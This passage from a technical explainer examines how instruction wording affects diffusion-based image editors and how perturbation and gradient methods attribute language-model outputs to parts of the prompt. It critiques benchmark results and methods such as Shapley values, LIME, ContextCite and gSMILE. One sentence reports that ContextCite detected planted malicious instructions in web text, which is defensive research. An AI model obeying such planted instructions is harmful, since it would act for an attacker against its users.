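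Tuning is a less convincing explanation for merging's lower local variance on the small models. Sadrieh searched for good learning rates (the size of each training step) for the baselines, but gave the merging methods the median of those rates without a separate search. On both small models, this was the same rate that ordinary training used. The steadiest baseline run still had a local variance of 0.103 on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.111 on Qwen3 0.6B, far above the results with merging. Sadrieh acknowledges that more tuning could have improved PPCL and CoIN. The significance tests resampled the test questions, not the training runs, so they don't show how much retraining the models would change the results.

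## How the wording of an instruction changes an image edit

Rewording an instruction can make an image editor miss the requested change or alter parts of the image that nobody mentioned.

### From words to pixels

Most editors are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field, describe the usual design. An encoder compresses an image into a latent, a smaller grid of numbers. In training, the developers mix the latent z₀ with random noise ε:

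zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

When αₜ is close to 1, the image is nearly intact, and when it is close to 0, almost only noise remains. The network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy latent zₜ and a text. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, often 30 to 50 times. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels. InstructPix2Pix, an influential editor from 2023, also feeds the latent of the source image into the network at every step.

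The instruction goes through a text encoder, which turns each token into a vector. Many editors use the text encoder of CLIP, a model that learned from millions of captioned images to give an image and a matching text similar vectors. Cross-attention then links the token vectors to places in the image. Each position in the latent produces a query vector q, and each token i produces a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The position receives a weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with weights

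wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of a key. With the instruction "put a blue hat on the cat", positions around the cat's head should give "hat" a large weight, and positions in the background a small one. (Some attribution methods draw these weights as heat maps.) The weights at each position add up to 1, so an extra word takes some weight from the others. Replacing a word can also change the vectors of its neighbours, because the text encoder reads words in context.

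### Two guidance scales

During training, the developers of InstructPix2Pix sometimes left out the instruction, the source image or both, so the network can predict the noise with or without each of them. At every step of an edit, it makes three predictions and combines them:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, ∅) + s_I · [ε(z, I, ∅) − ε(z, ∅, ∅)] + s_T · [ε(z, I, T) − ε(z, I, ∅)]

I is the source image, T is the instruction and ∅ is an empty input. Raising the image scale s_I keeps the result closer to the source, but the edit may barely show. Raising the text scale s_T strengthens the instruction's effect, but may also alter the rest of the image. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (Chiranjeev, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) used a text scale of 7.5 and an image scale of 2 for its editor, IABEdit.

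The text scale also multiplies the differences in prediction that a change of wording causes. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the network predicts 0.10 with no inputs, 0.20 with the image, and 0.23 with the image and the instruction. With IABEdit's scales, the combined prediction is 0.525. If a rewording raises the 0.23 to 0.25, the combined prediction rises to 0.675, so a difference of 0.02 becomes 0.15. The next step starts from a different latent, so the gap can grow or shrink over the remaining steps.

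### Editors of 2025 and 2026

A text encoder that doesn't receive the source image encodes "make it brighter" the same way whether "it" is a lamp or the sky. Many recent editors therefore pass the instruction and the image together through a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. *VIBE* (Alekseenko, Gordeev and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model with 2 billion parameters, which takes both inputs along with special tokens with trained vectors. A small connector network converts the hidden states of those tokens into a form the diffusion model can use.

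Other editors differ in how they take in the source image or generate the new one. FLUX.1 Kontext adds the source image to the network's input as extra tokens. Autoregressive editors generate an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text, and hybrid editors combine this method with diffusion.

Some systems also rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. The editor MGIE uses a language model to expand short instructions into more expressive ones. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 adds detail to prompts by default. Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *MetaLogic* by starting every prompt with a request to use it unchanged. A rewriter could reduce sensitivity to wording by turning two phrasings into the same text, or increase it by adding different details to each. Someone who sees only the final image can't tell whether the wording affected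 the rewriter or the image model. VIBE inserts instructions into a fixed question about what the image would look like, without rewriting them.

### Why the seed has to stay fixed

The random seed is the number that determines the starting noise. If two wordings start from different noise, their images will differ even if the wording has no effect. A fair comparison uses the same seed for both wordings, so that any difference in the first step comes from the text. It also covers several seeds, because a wording that works better with one seed may work worse with another. When a product doesn't let users set the seed, a researcher has to run each wording repeatedly to estimate how much the images vary by chance.

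### Original and reworded instructions

*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents I2EBench 2.0, a benchmark with over 2,000 images and 6,700 instructions. Human annotators wrote instructions for 16 kinds of edit, with about 140 images for each kind, and ChatGPT reworded the instructions. For most edits of objects and backgrounds, GPT-4V, a vision-language model, judged whether the edit had succeeded.

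The abstract mentions eight editors, but the results cover ten. The two additional editors, FLUX Kontext and Qwen-Image, are the strongest overall. The table shows the percentage of successful edits with the original instructions and then with the reworded ones.

| Editor | Removing an object | Replacing an object | Changing a colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | 42.1 → 12.9 | 86.4 → 67.9 | 30.0 → 35.0 |
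| InstructDiffusion | 65.7 → 22.1 | 42.9 → 47.1 | 53.6 → 48.6 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 25.0 → 7.1 | 44.3 → 47.1 | 49.3 → 43.6 |
| MagicBrush | 32.1 → 12.1 | 58.6 → 62.1 | 55.7 → 54.3 |
| MGIE | 37.9 → 22.9 | 65.7 → 43.6 | 32.9 → 37.9 |
| InstructEdit | 5.0 → 3.6 | 4.4 → 4.4 | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| InstructAny2Pix | 46.8 → 43.9 | 38.2 → 48.5 | 12.3 → 12.3 |
| HQ-Edit | 23.7 → 24.5 | 47.1 → 50.0 | 27.5 → 26.1 |
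| FLUX Kontext | 64.8 → 50.4 | 62.5 → 83.8 | 78.3 → 73.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 → 74.1 | 88.2 → 97.1 | 83.3 → 79.7 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that most editors are robust to rewording, except that the first four in the table get much worse at removing objects. But MGIE and FLUX Kontext also lost about 15 points on removal. On replacing objects, HIVE and MGIE lost about 20 points, while FLUX Kontext gained 21. On the other four kinds of edit that GPT-4V judged (counting, direction, background and colour), no score moved by more than 11 points, and some rose while others fell. With 140 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so many of the smaller changes could be chance. Individual images can also flip between success and failure while the average stays stable, as happens with language models.

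The large drops in object-removal scores don't depend on which model judges the images. With the reworded instructions, InstructDiffusion's score fell from 69.1% to 21.6% when Qwen3-VL-8B judged the same images, and from 55.4% to 21.6% when LLaVA-1.5 did. Rewording also lowered removal scores in a test of two to five consecutive edits, all of which had to succeed. InstructDiffusion's score fell from 24.3% to 5.3%, while Qwen-Image's fell only from 43.2% to 39.1%.

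Ma and colleagues attribute the stable editors' stability to their use of language models to process instructions, but MGIE also uses one and was among the less stable editors. Another possible reason is that the annotators nearly always wrote "remove … from the image", so an editor that has learned to respond to the word "remove" may do nothing when the verb changes. The benchmark's automatic rating of visual appeal fits this explanation. On object removal, InstructDiffusion's rating rose from 4.82 to 5.52 with the reworded instructions and HIVE's from 5.29 to 5.76, as expected if these editors more often left a good photograph unchanged. Success rates for each verb would be a more direct test.

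### "Without", "devoid" and other negative wordings

Chiranjeev and colleagues studied negative phrasing. They used RealEdit, a set of 560 images with instructions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword every instruction in three ways. Morphological rewordings put the negation inside a word, as in "non-yellow" or "unfluffy". Lexical ones use words such as "empty" or "devoid", and syntactic ones use "without" or "do not".

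The main score, shown in the table, is the harmonic mean of two CLIP-based similarities, one between the source image and the edited image and the other between the edited image and the text. It is high only if both similarities are high.

| Editor | Simple | Morphological | Lexical | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-InstructPix2Pix | 41.67 | 41.44 | 41.93 | 42.09 |
| SuperEdit | 40.24 | 40.38 | 40.41 | 40.64 |
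| IABEdit | 42.00 | 41.74 | 41.79 | 42.12 |

The scores don't support the paper's claim that editors do better with simple instructions and often struggle with the other kinds. No editor's score varies by more than 0.65 points, and all three editors score highest on the syntactic rewordings. But in some of the paper's examples, both IABEdit and SuperEdit carry out a simple instruction correctly and fail when the reworded version contains "devoid", "off" or "less". Either such failures are rare, or the score doesn't reflect them.

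The score may be unreliable. CLIP is poor at logic and fine distinctions, so an image that still contains chairs may match "a room without chairs" quite well. The rewordings may also not be exactly equivalent, since "non-yellow" leaves the new colour open.

Chiranjeev and colleagues describe another failure, "keyword fixation", in FLUX.1 Kontext and BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images. These editors sometimes react to a single word, such as "car" or "fries", and ignore the rest of the instruction. In one example, the editor puts a car on top of a bike already in the image. The evidence is a set of selected images, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

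IABEdit checks the meaning of the edited image during training. A fixed vision-language model describes the correct edited image from the training data, and a second one learns to produce the same description from the editor's output. The gap between their next-token distributions becomes a loss, and its gradient passes back through the second model into the editor. The check applies only to training examples with little noise, where a single step gives a usable estimate of the finished image. Users don't need either vision-language model to run the editor.

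Adding this loss raised the harmonic mean on RealEdit by 2.47 points over ordinary diffusion training, so it seems to help with editing in general. The loss doesn't train the editor on different wordings of the same request, which Chiranjeev and colleagues leave to future work.

### Logically equivalent prompts

Two studies tested wording under more controlled conditions, using image generators that start from text alone. Shen and colleagues wrote 800 pairs of prompts that are supposed to be logically equivalent, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat". They used an object detector to compare the two images from each pair, and counted the pair as misaligned if the images differed in their objects, the number of each object or, where the prompt specified positions, the arrangement. Flux.dev produced misaligned images for 59% of pairs and DALL-E 3 for 71%.

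Most of the pairs were harder than the one above. For Flux.dev, the rate was 21% for prompts that joined objects with "and" but gave no positions, 63% on average for prompts with vertical positions, and up to 85% for prompts with horizontal positions. Some prompts with "or" were so convoluted that the models printed parts of the prompt in the image.

The results include no baseline from pairs of images made with the same prompt, so they don't show how much of the misalignment comes from wording. If a generator drew the wrong objects in 12% of images regardless of wording, only one image would be right in 21% of pairs, the same rate as for Flux.dev's simplest prompts.

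Some of the prompts also allow more than one correct image. One template says that it is not the case that there is no cat and no dog. An image with only a cat or only a dog satisfies this, but the detector would report a mismatch. The printed counting template pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog", which are different requests, although an example in the text is correct. The detector also adds some error, since about one in ten of the flagged pairs that Shen and colleagues inspected was not a real mismatch.

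### Paraphrases and inversion

Some editing methods rely on inversion. They search for the starting noise that would have produced the source image, then generate the image again from that noise with a changed prompt. If the inversion is inaccurate, the edit will also change parts of the image that should stay the same. Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026), in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, tested how the prompt affects this process. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, recovered the noise, and regenerated the images with the same prompt. They measured the match as

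PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels, which range from 0 to 255. PSNR is in decibels (dB), and each extra 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error.

ChatGPT wrote ten paraphrases for each of three subjects, and Zeng and colleagues ran each paraphrase with ten seeds. For a cat on a wooden table, the average PSNR was 30.3 dB with the worst paraphrase ("positioned on top of a brown wooden table") and 54.3 dB with the best ("seated on the surface of a wooden table"). The averages ranged only from 12.8 to 17.1 dB for a squirrel on a fence and from 7.7 to 12.8 dB for the print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. Zeng and colleagues conclude that wording matters in borderline cases, but that some subjects are hard to reconstruct with any wording.

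Much of the wide range for the cat may be due to chance. Individual reconstructions often either fail badly or succeed almost perfectly. With the prompt "a plant against a wall", one seed gave 8.6 dB and another gave 64.5 dB. If the cat images behave similarly, 30 dB corresponds to about four successes in ten runs and 54 dB to about eight. If ten paraphrases all had the same 60% chance of success, the best would typically have four or five more successes than the worst. Running more seeds per paraphrase would show whether chance explains the range. The worst paraphrase also adds the colour brown, which slightly changes the meaning.

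Changing the subject of the image had a clearer effect. In a grid of 14 subjects and 10 settings, squirrels averaged 15.0 dB and dogs 47.7 dB. The subject accounted for 25.3% of the variance and the setting for 3.0%. Guidance offers a partial explanation. Across 700 prompts, reconstructions tended to be worse when the text pushed the denoising further from its unprompted course (correlation −0.69). But this push was almost the same for the two seeds of the plant prompt, so it can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

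### Instructions written by machines

Language models wrote both sets of reworded editing instructions and the paraphrases in the inversion study. Much of the training data also comes from models. The training set for InstructPix2Pix, for example, was built using GPT-3. Zang and colleagues describe pipelines in which one model finds an object, a second outlines it and a third fills the gap, producing a pair of images from before and after the removal. Developers often reverse such a pair to create an example of adding an object.

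Alekseenko and colleagues say that instructions from annotators and language models can differ from real requests in phrasing, ambiguity and intent, so they based VIBE's instructions on real user queries. A user might type "lose the guy on the left", where a data pipeline would produce "Remove the man from the image", and an editor that handles ChatGPT's synonyms for "remove" may still fail on "lose".

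I2EBench 2.0 doesn't test ambiguous or malformed requests. Ma and colleagues left those for later versions and deliberately used clear, feasible instructions so that each had a definite right answer. The benchmark could therefore underestimate how much wording matters to users. It could also overestimate the effect if ChatGPT used stranger verbs than people do.

### What automatic scores miss

CLIP scores and model judges can rank editors very differently on how well they follow instructions. On RealEdit, SuperEdit had the lowest CLIP similarity between edited image and text of the 12 editors that Chiranjeev and colleagues compared. But when GPT-4o graded eight of them, SuperEdit had the highest share of edits that acceptably followed the instruction, at 67%. InstructPix2Pix had a higher CLIP score but reached only 52%. Developers also use CLIP to filter out bad training examples, so mistakes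 that CLIP can't detect may end up in editors' training data.

A model judge evaluates only what its question covers. For object removal in I2EBench 2.0, the question is whether the object is still visible, so an editor that smears half the image can pass. For object replacement, the question is whether the new object is present, so an editor can pass by adding a dog next to the cat it should have replaced. The benchmark measures damage to the rest of the image separately, and InstructEdit has the best score of all ten editors on that measure. But InstructEdit succeeds in only about 5% of object removals, so it may preserve images well mainly because it rarely changes them.

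Model judges and people can prefer different editors. GPT-4o rated SuperEdit's image quality at 4.01 out of 5 and IABEdit's at 3.54. In a blind test, 30 people chose IABEdit's image as the best in quality 37.6% of the time and SuperEdit's 31.5%. Chiranjeev and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of images, since GPT-4o graded all 560 and the people saw only 30. Having GPT-4o and people grade the same 30 images would test this explanation.

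## Attribution by changing the prompt and watching the output

Perturbation methods estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to an output by changing the prompt and running the model again. They don't need access to the model's internals, so many of them work on commercial models that return only text. They all follow the same recipe:

1. Split the prompt into units, such as words, phrases or sentences.
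2. Remove or replace some of the units.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt.
4. Turn the change in the output into a number.
5. Use these numbers to give each unit a score.

An attribution score depends on how the prompt is split into units and what replaces them. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes tools for controlling both in Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. Its example is the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Deleting only "Palm" would leave a city that doesn't exist, and the model might respond to the strange text instead of the missing information. Captum therefore lets users treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with another city, such as Seattle. Users can also group the city and state so that they change together, which avoids prompts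 like "Seattle, FL". Swapping in Seattle, however, measures the effect of living in Palm Coast rather than Seattle, while deleting the city measures the effect of mentioning one at all.

### Turning text into a number

Scoring a unit involves subtracting one result from another, which is impossible with two pieces of text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare several ways to convert text into a number as part of a framework called MExGen. One is to keep the original answer and calculate how probable it is under the altered prompt. If the original answer has ℓ tokens y₁ to y_ℓ and x is the altered prompt, the number is the average log probability

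S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The other approach is to let the model write a new answer and measure how similar it is to the original. For example, a researcher can turn both texts into vectors and take their cosine similarity, or use BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two texts by their vectors.

Log probability can register changes too small to alter the visible answer, while the similarity between outputs doesn't register them at temperature 0. Measuring log probability also adds no sampling noise, because the model scores an existing text instead of writing a new one.

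But log probability, like the POSIX index, can change with a harmless change of phrasing. Similarity measures can instead miss a change in meaning. Some will rate "You should see a doctor" and "You should not see a doctor" as close because the sentences share nearly all their words. Log probability also requires more access to the model. The altered prompt may make the original tokens very unlikely, so a service that reports only the few most probable tokens may leave out the ones that matter.

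On news summaries written by a small model, log probability ranked the parts of the article differently from the similarity measures, of which BERTScore gave the closest rankings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probability where it is available, because its rankings held up well under every measure they used to check them. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, however, significantly more people thought BERTScore gave the more faithful explanations. The researchers infer that having access only to text may sometimes be no disadvantage. The survey is weak evidence for this because, as they acknowledge, it measured how faithful the explanations seemed, not how faithful they were.

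### Deleting one unit at a time

The simplest way to assign scores is leave-one-out deletion. If f(X) is the number for the full prompt X, then the score of unit i is

φᵢ = f(X) − f(X without i)

A prompt with n units needs n + 1 model calls, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion.

This method fails when two units can replace each other. Suppose the prompt is "Describe a village on a snowy winter morning", and f is 1 if the model describes snow and 0 if it doesn't. Either "snowy" or "winter" is enough to make it do so:

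| Words kept | Snow in the description (f) |
|---|---|
| "snowy" and "winter" | 1 |
| "snowy" only | 1 |
| "winter" only | 1 |
| neither | 0 |

If a prompt contains both "snowy" and "winter", deleting either word alone doesn't change the output, because the other word is still there. Both words therefore score zero, even though deleting them together removes the snow.

Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If the model described snow only when both words were present, deleting either one would remove the snow. Each word would then score 1, for a total of 2, although f can only change by 1.

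### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a prompt, they average the effect of adding a unit over every possible set of other units:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of units that don't include i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the units in S come before i in a random ordering of all n units.

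For "snowy", S can be empty or contain only "winter", and each case has a weight of ½. Adding "snowy" to the empty set raises f from 0 to 1, while adding it to "winter" leaves f at 1. The Shapley value is therefore ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. By the same calculation, "winter" also gets ½, so the two words share the credit equally. These values don't mean that deleting one of the words would make snow half as likely, since deleting only one has no effect.

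This division has three attractive properties. The values add up to the difference between the output for the full prompt and the output for the empty one (efficiency). Units that contribute equally to every set get equal values (symmetry), and a unit that never changes the output gets zero.

With n units there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as n grows. Captum can estimate them by sampling. It puts the units in a random order, adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each unit's changes over several orders.

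Miglani and colleagues used this method to find out why a model might list golfing among Dave's interests. Palm Coast scored 1.08, the job as a lawyer 0.76, Florida 0.61, the name Dave 0.47 and the pronoun "His" 0.22. Their tool works with log probabilities, so a score of 1.08 means that Palm Coast made golfing about three times as likely. The paper describes the scores as effects on the probability itself, but a probability can't rise by more than 1. Together, the five scores correspond to a factor of about 23. The name and the pronoun both lowered the score for cooking, which could indicate a gender bias.

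### Fitting a simple model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method from 2016, fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a particular input. It creates many altered prompts and describes each by a list z of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a unit is present. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

Σⱼ πⱼ · (w₀ + w · zⱼ − fⱼ)²

Here fⱼ is the result for altered prompt j, and πⱼ is larger when prompt j is closer to the original. Each unit's score is its weight in the fitted model.

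The scores depend on π. If all four versions of the snow prompt count equally, "snowy" and "winter" each score 0.5, the same as their Shapley values. If the original counts fully, each version with one word missing counts half, and the version without either word counts 1/16, both scores fall to 0.14. The more weight π gives to prompts close to the original, the more LIME's scores resemble those from leave-one-out. Kernel SHAP, a special case of LIME, uses a π that makes the scores approximate Shapley values.

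A linear surrogate can't represent that "snowy" and "winter" can substitute for each other. With equal weighting, it predicts 1.25 for the full prompt and 0.25 for the prompt without either word, instead of 1 and 0.

### Long prompts

Scoring every word of a long document takes many model calls, so MExGen first scores whole sentences. It then splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, keeps the others whole, and scores everything again. Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences in their tests on summaries.

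C-LIME is an adaptation of LIME, which by default uses thousands of altered prompts. C-LIME uses ten for each unit of text and changes at most three units at a time. For an article of 20 sentences with five phrases each, the first round takes 200 calls. Splitting three sentences into phrases leaves 17 sentences and 15 phrases, so the second round takes 320 calls. The total of 520 is about half the 1,000 calls needed to score all 100 phrases directly.

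MExGen can also use leave-one-out, which needs about a tenth as many calls as C-LIME. To compare the methods, the researchers removed the highest-ranked parts of each text and measured how much the output changed. On one set of news articles, C-LIME scored 14.7 and leave-one-out 14.1 (higher is better) with a small summarization model. With a larger model, C-LIME scored 21.3 and leave-one-out 18.4.

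A third option in MExGen, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by altering only a unit and its neighbours, up to two positions away in these tests, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. But if "snowy" and "winter" are far apart, L-SHAP never removes both at once, and both score zero again.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of calls in a different way. Their method explains which sentences of a supplied document led to a particular statement in the answer. It removes a random half of the sentences on average, calculates the probability p of the original statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear surrogate to the logit of p, ln(p / (1 − p)), which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit. If gⱼ is the logit for selection j, the method minimises

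Σⱼ (w₀ + w · zⱼ − gⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The last term, a LASSO penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so ContextCite can estimate more weights than there are calls, provided that only a few sentences matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 calls were enough for a document of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 99. Across three sets of documents and two models, ContextCite with 32 calls did as well as leave-one-out or better.

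If an answer needs several sentences together, randomly removing half of the text's sentences usually removes at least one that the answer needs. If it needs five, only about one in 32 calls would keep all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested up to 256 calls and found that more calls improved the results.

ContextCite finds the sentences that caused a model's statement, whether or not they support it, so it can reveal a sentence that the model misread or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. In tests with two kinds of planted instruction, ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time.

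*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out. Its techniques include scoring groups of sentences before single ones and substituting a smaller model, although smaller models give less faithful scores. *AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as another approximation of leave-one-out, but the two can disagree. If two sentences contain the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, while ContextCite can give credit to both because it sometimes removes both at once.

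ContextCite needs the model's probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also addresses attribution, but for commercial models that don't give access to their internals.

### Randomness and the number of calls

The properties of Shapley values assume that the same set of units always gives the same result. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens when the model samples its answers. The formula uses each set's result several times. If the model runs again for each use, the results differ slightly, and the scores no longer add up to the right total. A word with no real effect will also rarely score exactly zero.

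Storing and reusing each result restores the properties and reduces the number of calls. But a stored result may come from an unusual answer, and reusing it makes the model look less random than it is. Naudot and colleagues also consider averaging several answers for each set, which makes the scores more stable but doesn't by itself make them add up. A researcher could do both by storing the averages, which would take 320 calls with six units and five answers per set.

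They also test a sliding window, which calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table shows how the number of calls grows with the number of units.

| Method | Calls for n units | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 | 101 |
| Sliding window of three units | up to 8(n − 2) | 64 | 784 |
| C-LIME, one round | 10n | 100 | 1,000 |
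| Exact Shapley values, stored results | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| Exact Shapley values, no storage | about n · 2ⁿ | 10,240 | about 10³² |
| ContextCite | set by the user | 32 to 256 tested | 32 to 256 tested |

Naudot and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, using prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease, with each symptom treated as a unit. Shapley values computed with storage agreed most consistently with those computed without it, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and the sliding window fell in between. The version without storage served as the standard but was itself affected by randomness in the model's answers, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. Naudot and colleagues note that all these methods become less practical with reasoning models, because every call includes a long chain of thought.

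*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) objects that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text. *llmSHAP* partly answers this objection by showing when the Shapley properties hold once a researcher has converted the text to a number, but it doesn't show which number to use. Shapley values divide up the number the researcher chooses, so the credit can differ depending on whether that number is a similarity score or a log probability.

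### The smallest change that alters the answer

Contrastive methods look for a small change to the prompt that leads to a different answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes MiCE, CREST and Polyjuice among these methods. A search might replace a few words, run the model, and keep the smallest edit that flips the answer. In the earlier example of the patient whose arms ache, a model might answer "No" to "when I sneeze" and "Yes" if "sneeze" becomes "rest". Unlike a list of scores, the edit shows which difference mattered and in which direction.

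This approach also handles the snow example well. No change to a single word removes the snow, so the smallest successful edit changes both "snowy" and "winter". But the search can take a lot of computation. A ten-word prompt with five possible replacements for each word has 50 one-word edits and 1,125 two-word edits.

A researcher who tries more edits is also more likely to find one that changes the answer only because of its wording. To check for this, the researcher can compare the edit with a paraphrase of the same part of the prompt, as in the MedQA experiment on patients' gender. With longer outputs, the researcher also has to decide how different two texts must be to count as different answers.

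### gSMILE step by step

Dehghani's master's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2025), adapts LIME to generated text and images. Its method, gSMILE, measures changes with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into another.

gSMILE creates J altered versions of a prompt, each with some of the words removed. As in LIME, a list zⱼ of ones and zeros records which words version j contains. The model produces an output for each version.

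**Distance between outputs.** For text, gSMILE uses a form of the Wasserstein distance called Word Mover's Distance. (For edited images, it compares vectors from an image model.) It treats each text as a collection of words with equal total weight and finds the cheapest way to turn one collection into the other:

W = min_T Σₖ Σₗ Tₖₗ · d(wₖ, wₗ)

Tₖₗ is the amount of weight moved from word k of the first text to word l of the second, and d is the distance between the vectors of the two words. The amounts moved from each word must add up to its weight in the first text, and the amounts moved to each word must add up to its weight in the second. Take the texts "snow falls" and "rain falls", in which each word has a weight of ½. The weight on "falls" moves to the same word, a distance of 0. If the vectors for "snow" and "rain" are 0.8 apart, the distance between the texts is ½ × 0.8 = 0.4.

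The distance reflects how similar the words are in meaning but ignores their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a distance of zero.

Dehghani defines the change in output, Δⱼ, as the distance between the distributions of all outputs the model might give to the original and altered prompts. But the procedure compares one generated text with another, so some of the measured distance may be due to randomness. The constant in the final fit absorbs the part of this random distance that all the altered prompts share, but not the part that varies between them.

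**Significance test.** gSMILE then tests whether each distance could be due to chance. It pools the vectors of the original and new outputs, draws two random samples the same sizes as the original sets, and measures the distance between them, repeating this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a distance at least as large as the actual distance, and gSMILE discards altered prompts with a high p-value. The test doesn't measure the noise floor, which is how much the output varies between runs of the same prompt, because it only reshuffles two existing outputs.

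Discarding these prompts also removes useful evidence, because an unchanged output shows that the dropped words weren't needed. If a single word decides the output, the output changes only when that word is missing, so every altered prompt that passes the test lacks it. Without any prompts that contain the word, the fit can't estimate its effect. Keeping the prompts that fail the test and setting their distance to zero would avoid this problem.

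**Weights.** Altered prompts that are closer to the original count for more. If δⱼ is the Word Mover's Distance between the original prompt and version j, the weight is

wⱼ = exp(−(δⱼ / σ)²)

The constant σ controls how fast the weight falls. A version at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02. Some passages in the thesis base the weights on the distance between outputs, but the formulas use the distance between prompts.

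**Linear fit.** Finally, gSMILE finds the constant θ₀ and the coefficients θ that minimise

(1/J) Σⱼ wⱼ · (θ₀ + θ · zⱼ − Δⱼ)²

The coefficients are the word scores, which gSMILE displays as a heatmap over the prompt. An influential word should have a negative coefficient, because 1 means that the word is present, and keeping an important word keeps the output close to the original. The coefficient's magnitude shows how much the word matters. Dehghani justifies the linear fit with a first-order Taylor expansion, as Liu and Chu did for hidden states, but deleting one word from a short prompt may be too large a change for that approximation to be accurate.

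Dehghani timed gSMILE against LIME and BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, with 60 altered prompts each:

| Model | LIME | BayLIME | gSMILE | gSMILE compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | 156.8 s | 161.4 s | 170.7 s | +9% |
| LLaMA | 113.0 s | 116.4 s | 119.0 s | +5% |
| Claude | 355.1 s | 349.9 s | 373.0 s | +5% |

gSMILE was the slowest on all three models, which Dehghani attributes to the cost of computing the Wasserstein distance. But the differences are small, because all three methods spend most of their time waiting for the model. The timings probably leave out the full significance test. With 60 altered prompts, it would require six million distance calculations, and gSMILE took only 6 to 18 seconds longer than LIME.

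For short prompts, gSMILE may not save any model calls over computing exact Shapley values. Many of the tests in the thesis use the question "What is the meaning of life?", which has six words and so 64 possible combinations of kept and dropped words. Dehghani tested gSMILE on it with 32 to 256 altered prompts, so the larger sets must contain repeats if the method only keeps or drops words. Exact Shapley values would take 64 calls if each result is stored and reused, and they don't require choosing σ or using a linear approximation.

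## Attribution from gradients, attention and internal circuits

Someone who has a model's weights can estimate which words mattered from the model's internal calculations, without rerunning it on dozens of altered prompts.

### Gradients

A model turns each token into an embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Gradient saliency takes the gradient of the output's log probability with respect to that vector. The token's score is the gradient's length, which also appears in Liu and Chu's bound on prompt sensitivity:

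s = √(Σₖ gₖ²)

where gₖ are the numbers in the gradient. A length is never negative, so it can't separate words that supported the output from words that opposed it. Multiplying each gₖ by the matching number in the embedding and adding up the products gives a signed score, known as gradient times input.

Both scores fail when the output has reached its limit. In the earlier example, either "snowy" or "winter" was enough to make a model describe snow. Let a and b measure how strongly each word is present, from 0 to 1, and let the chance of snow be f = min(1, a + b). With both words fully present, slightly reducing either leaves f at 1. The gradients are therefore zero, so both words score zero, as they did with leave-one-out deletion.

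Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input B to the real input X. The score for number i in the input is

φᵢ = (Xᵢ − Bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(B + α(X − B)) / ∂xᵢ dα

If the baseline contains neither word, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. Both gradients are 1 until each word is half present, and 0 after that. Each word therefore scores ½, the same as its Shapley value. The scores always add up to f(X) − f(B).

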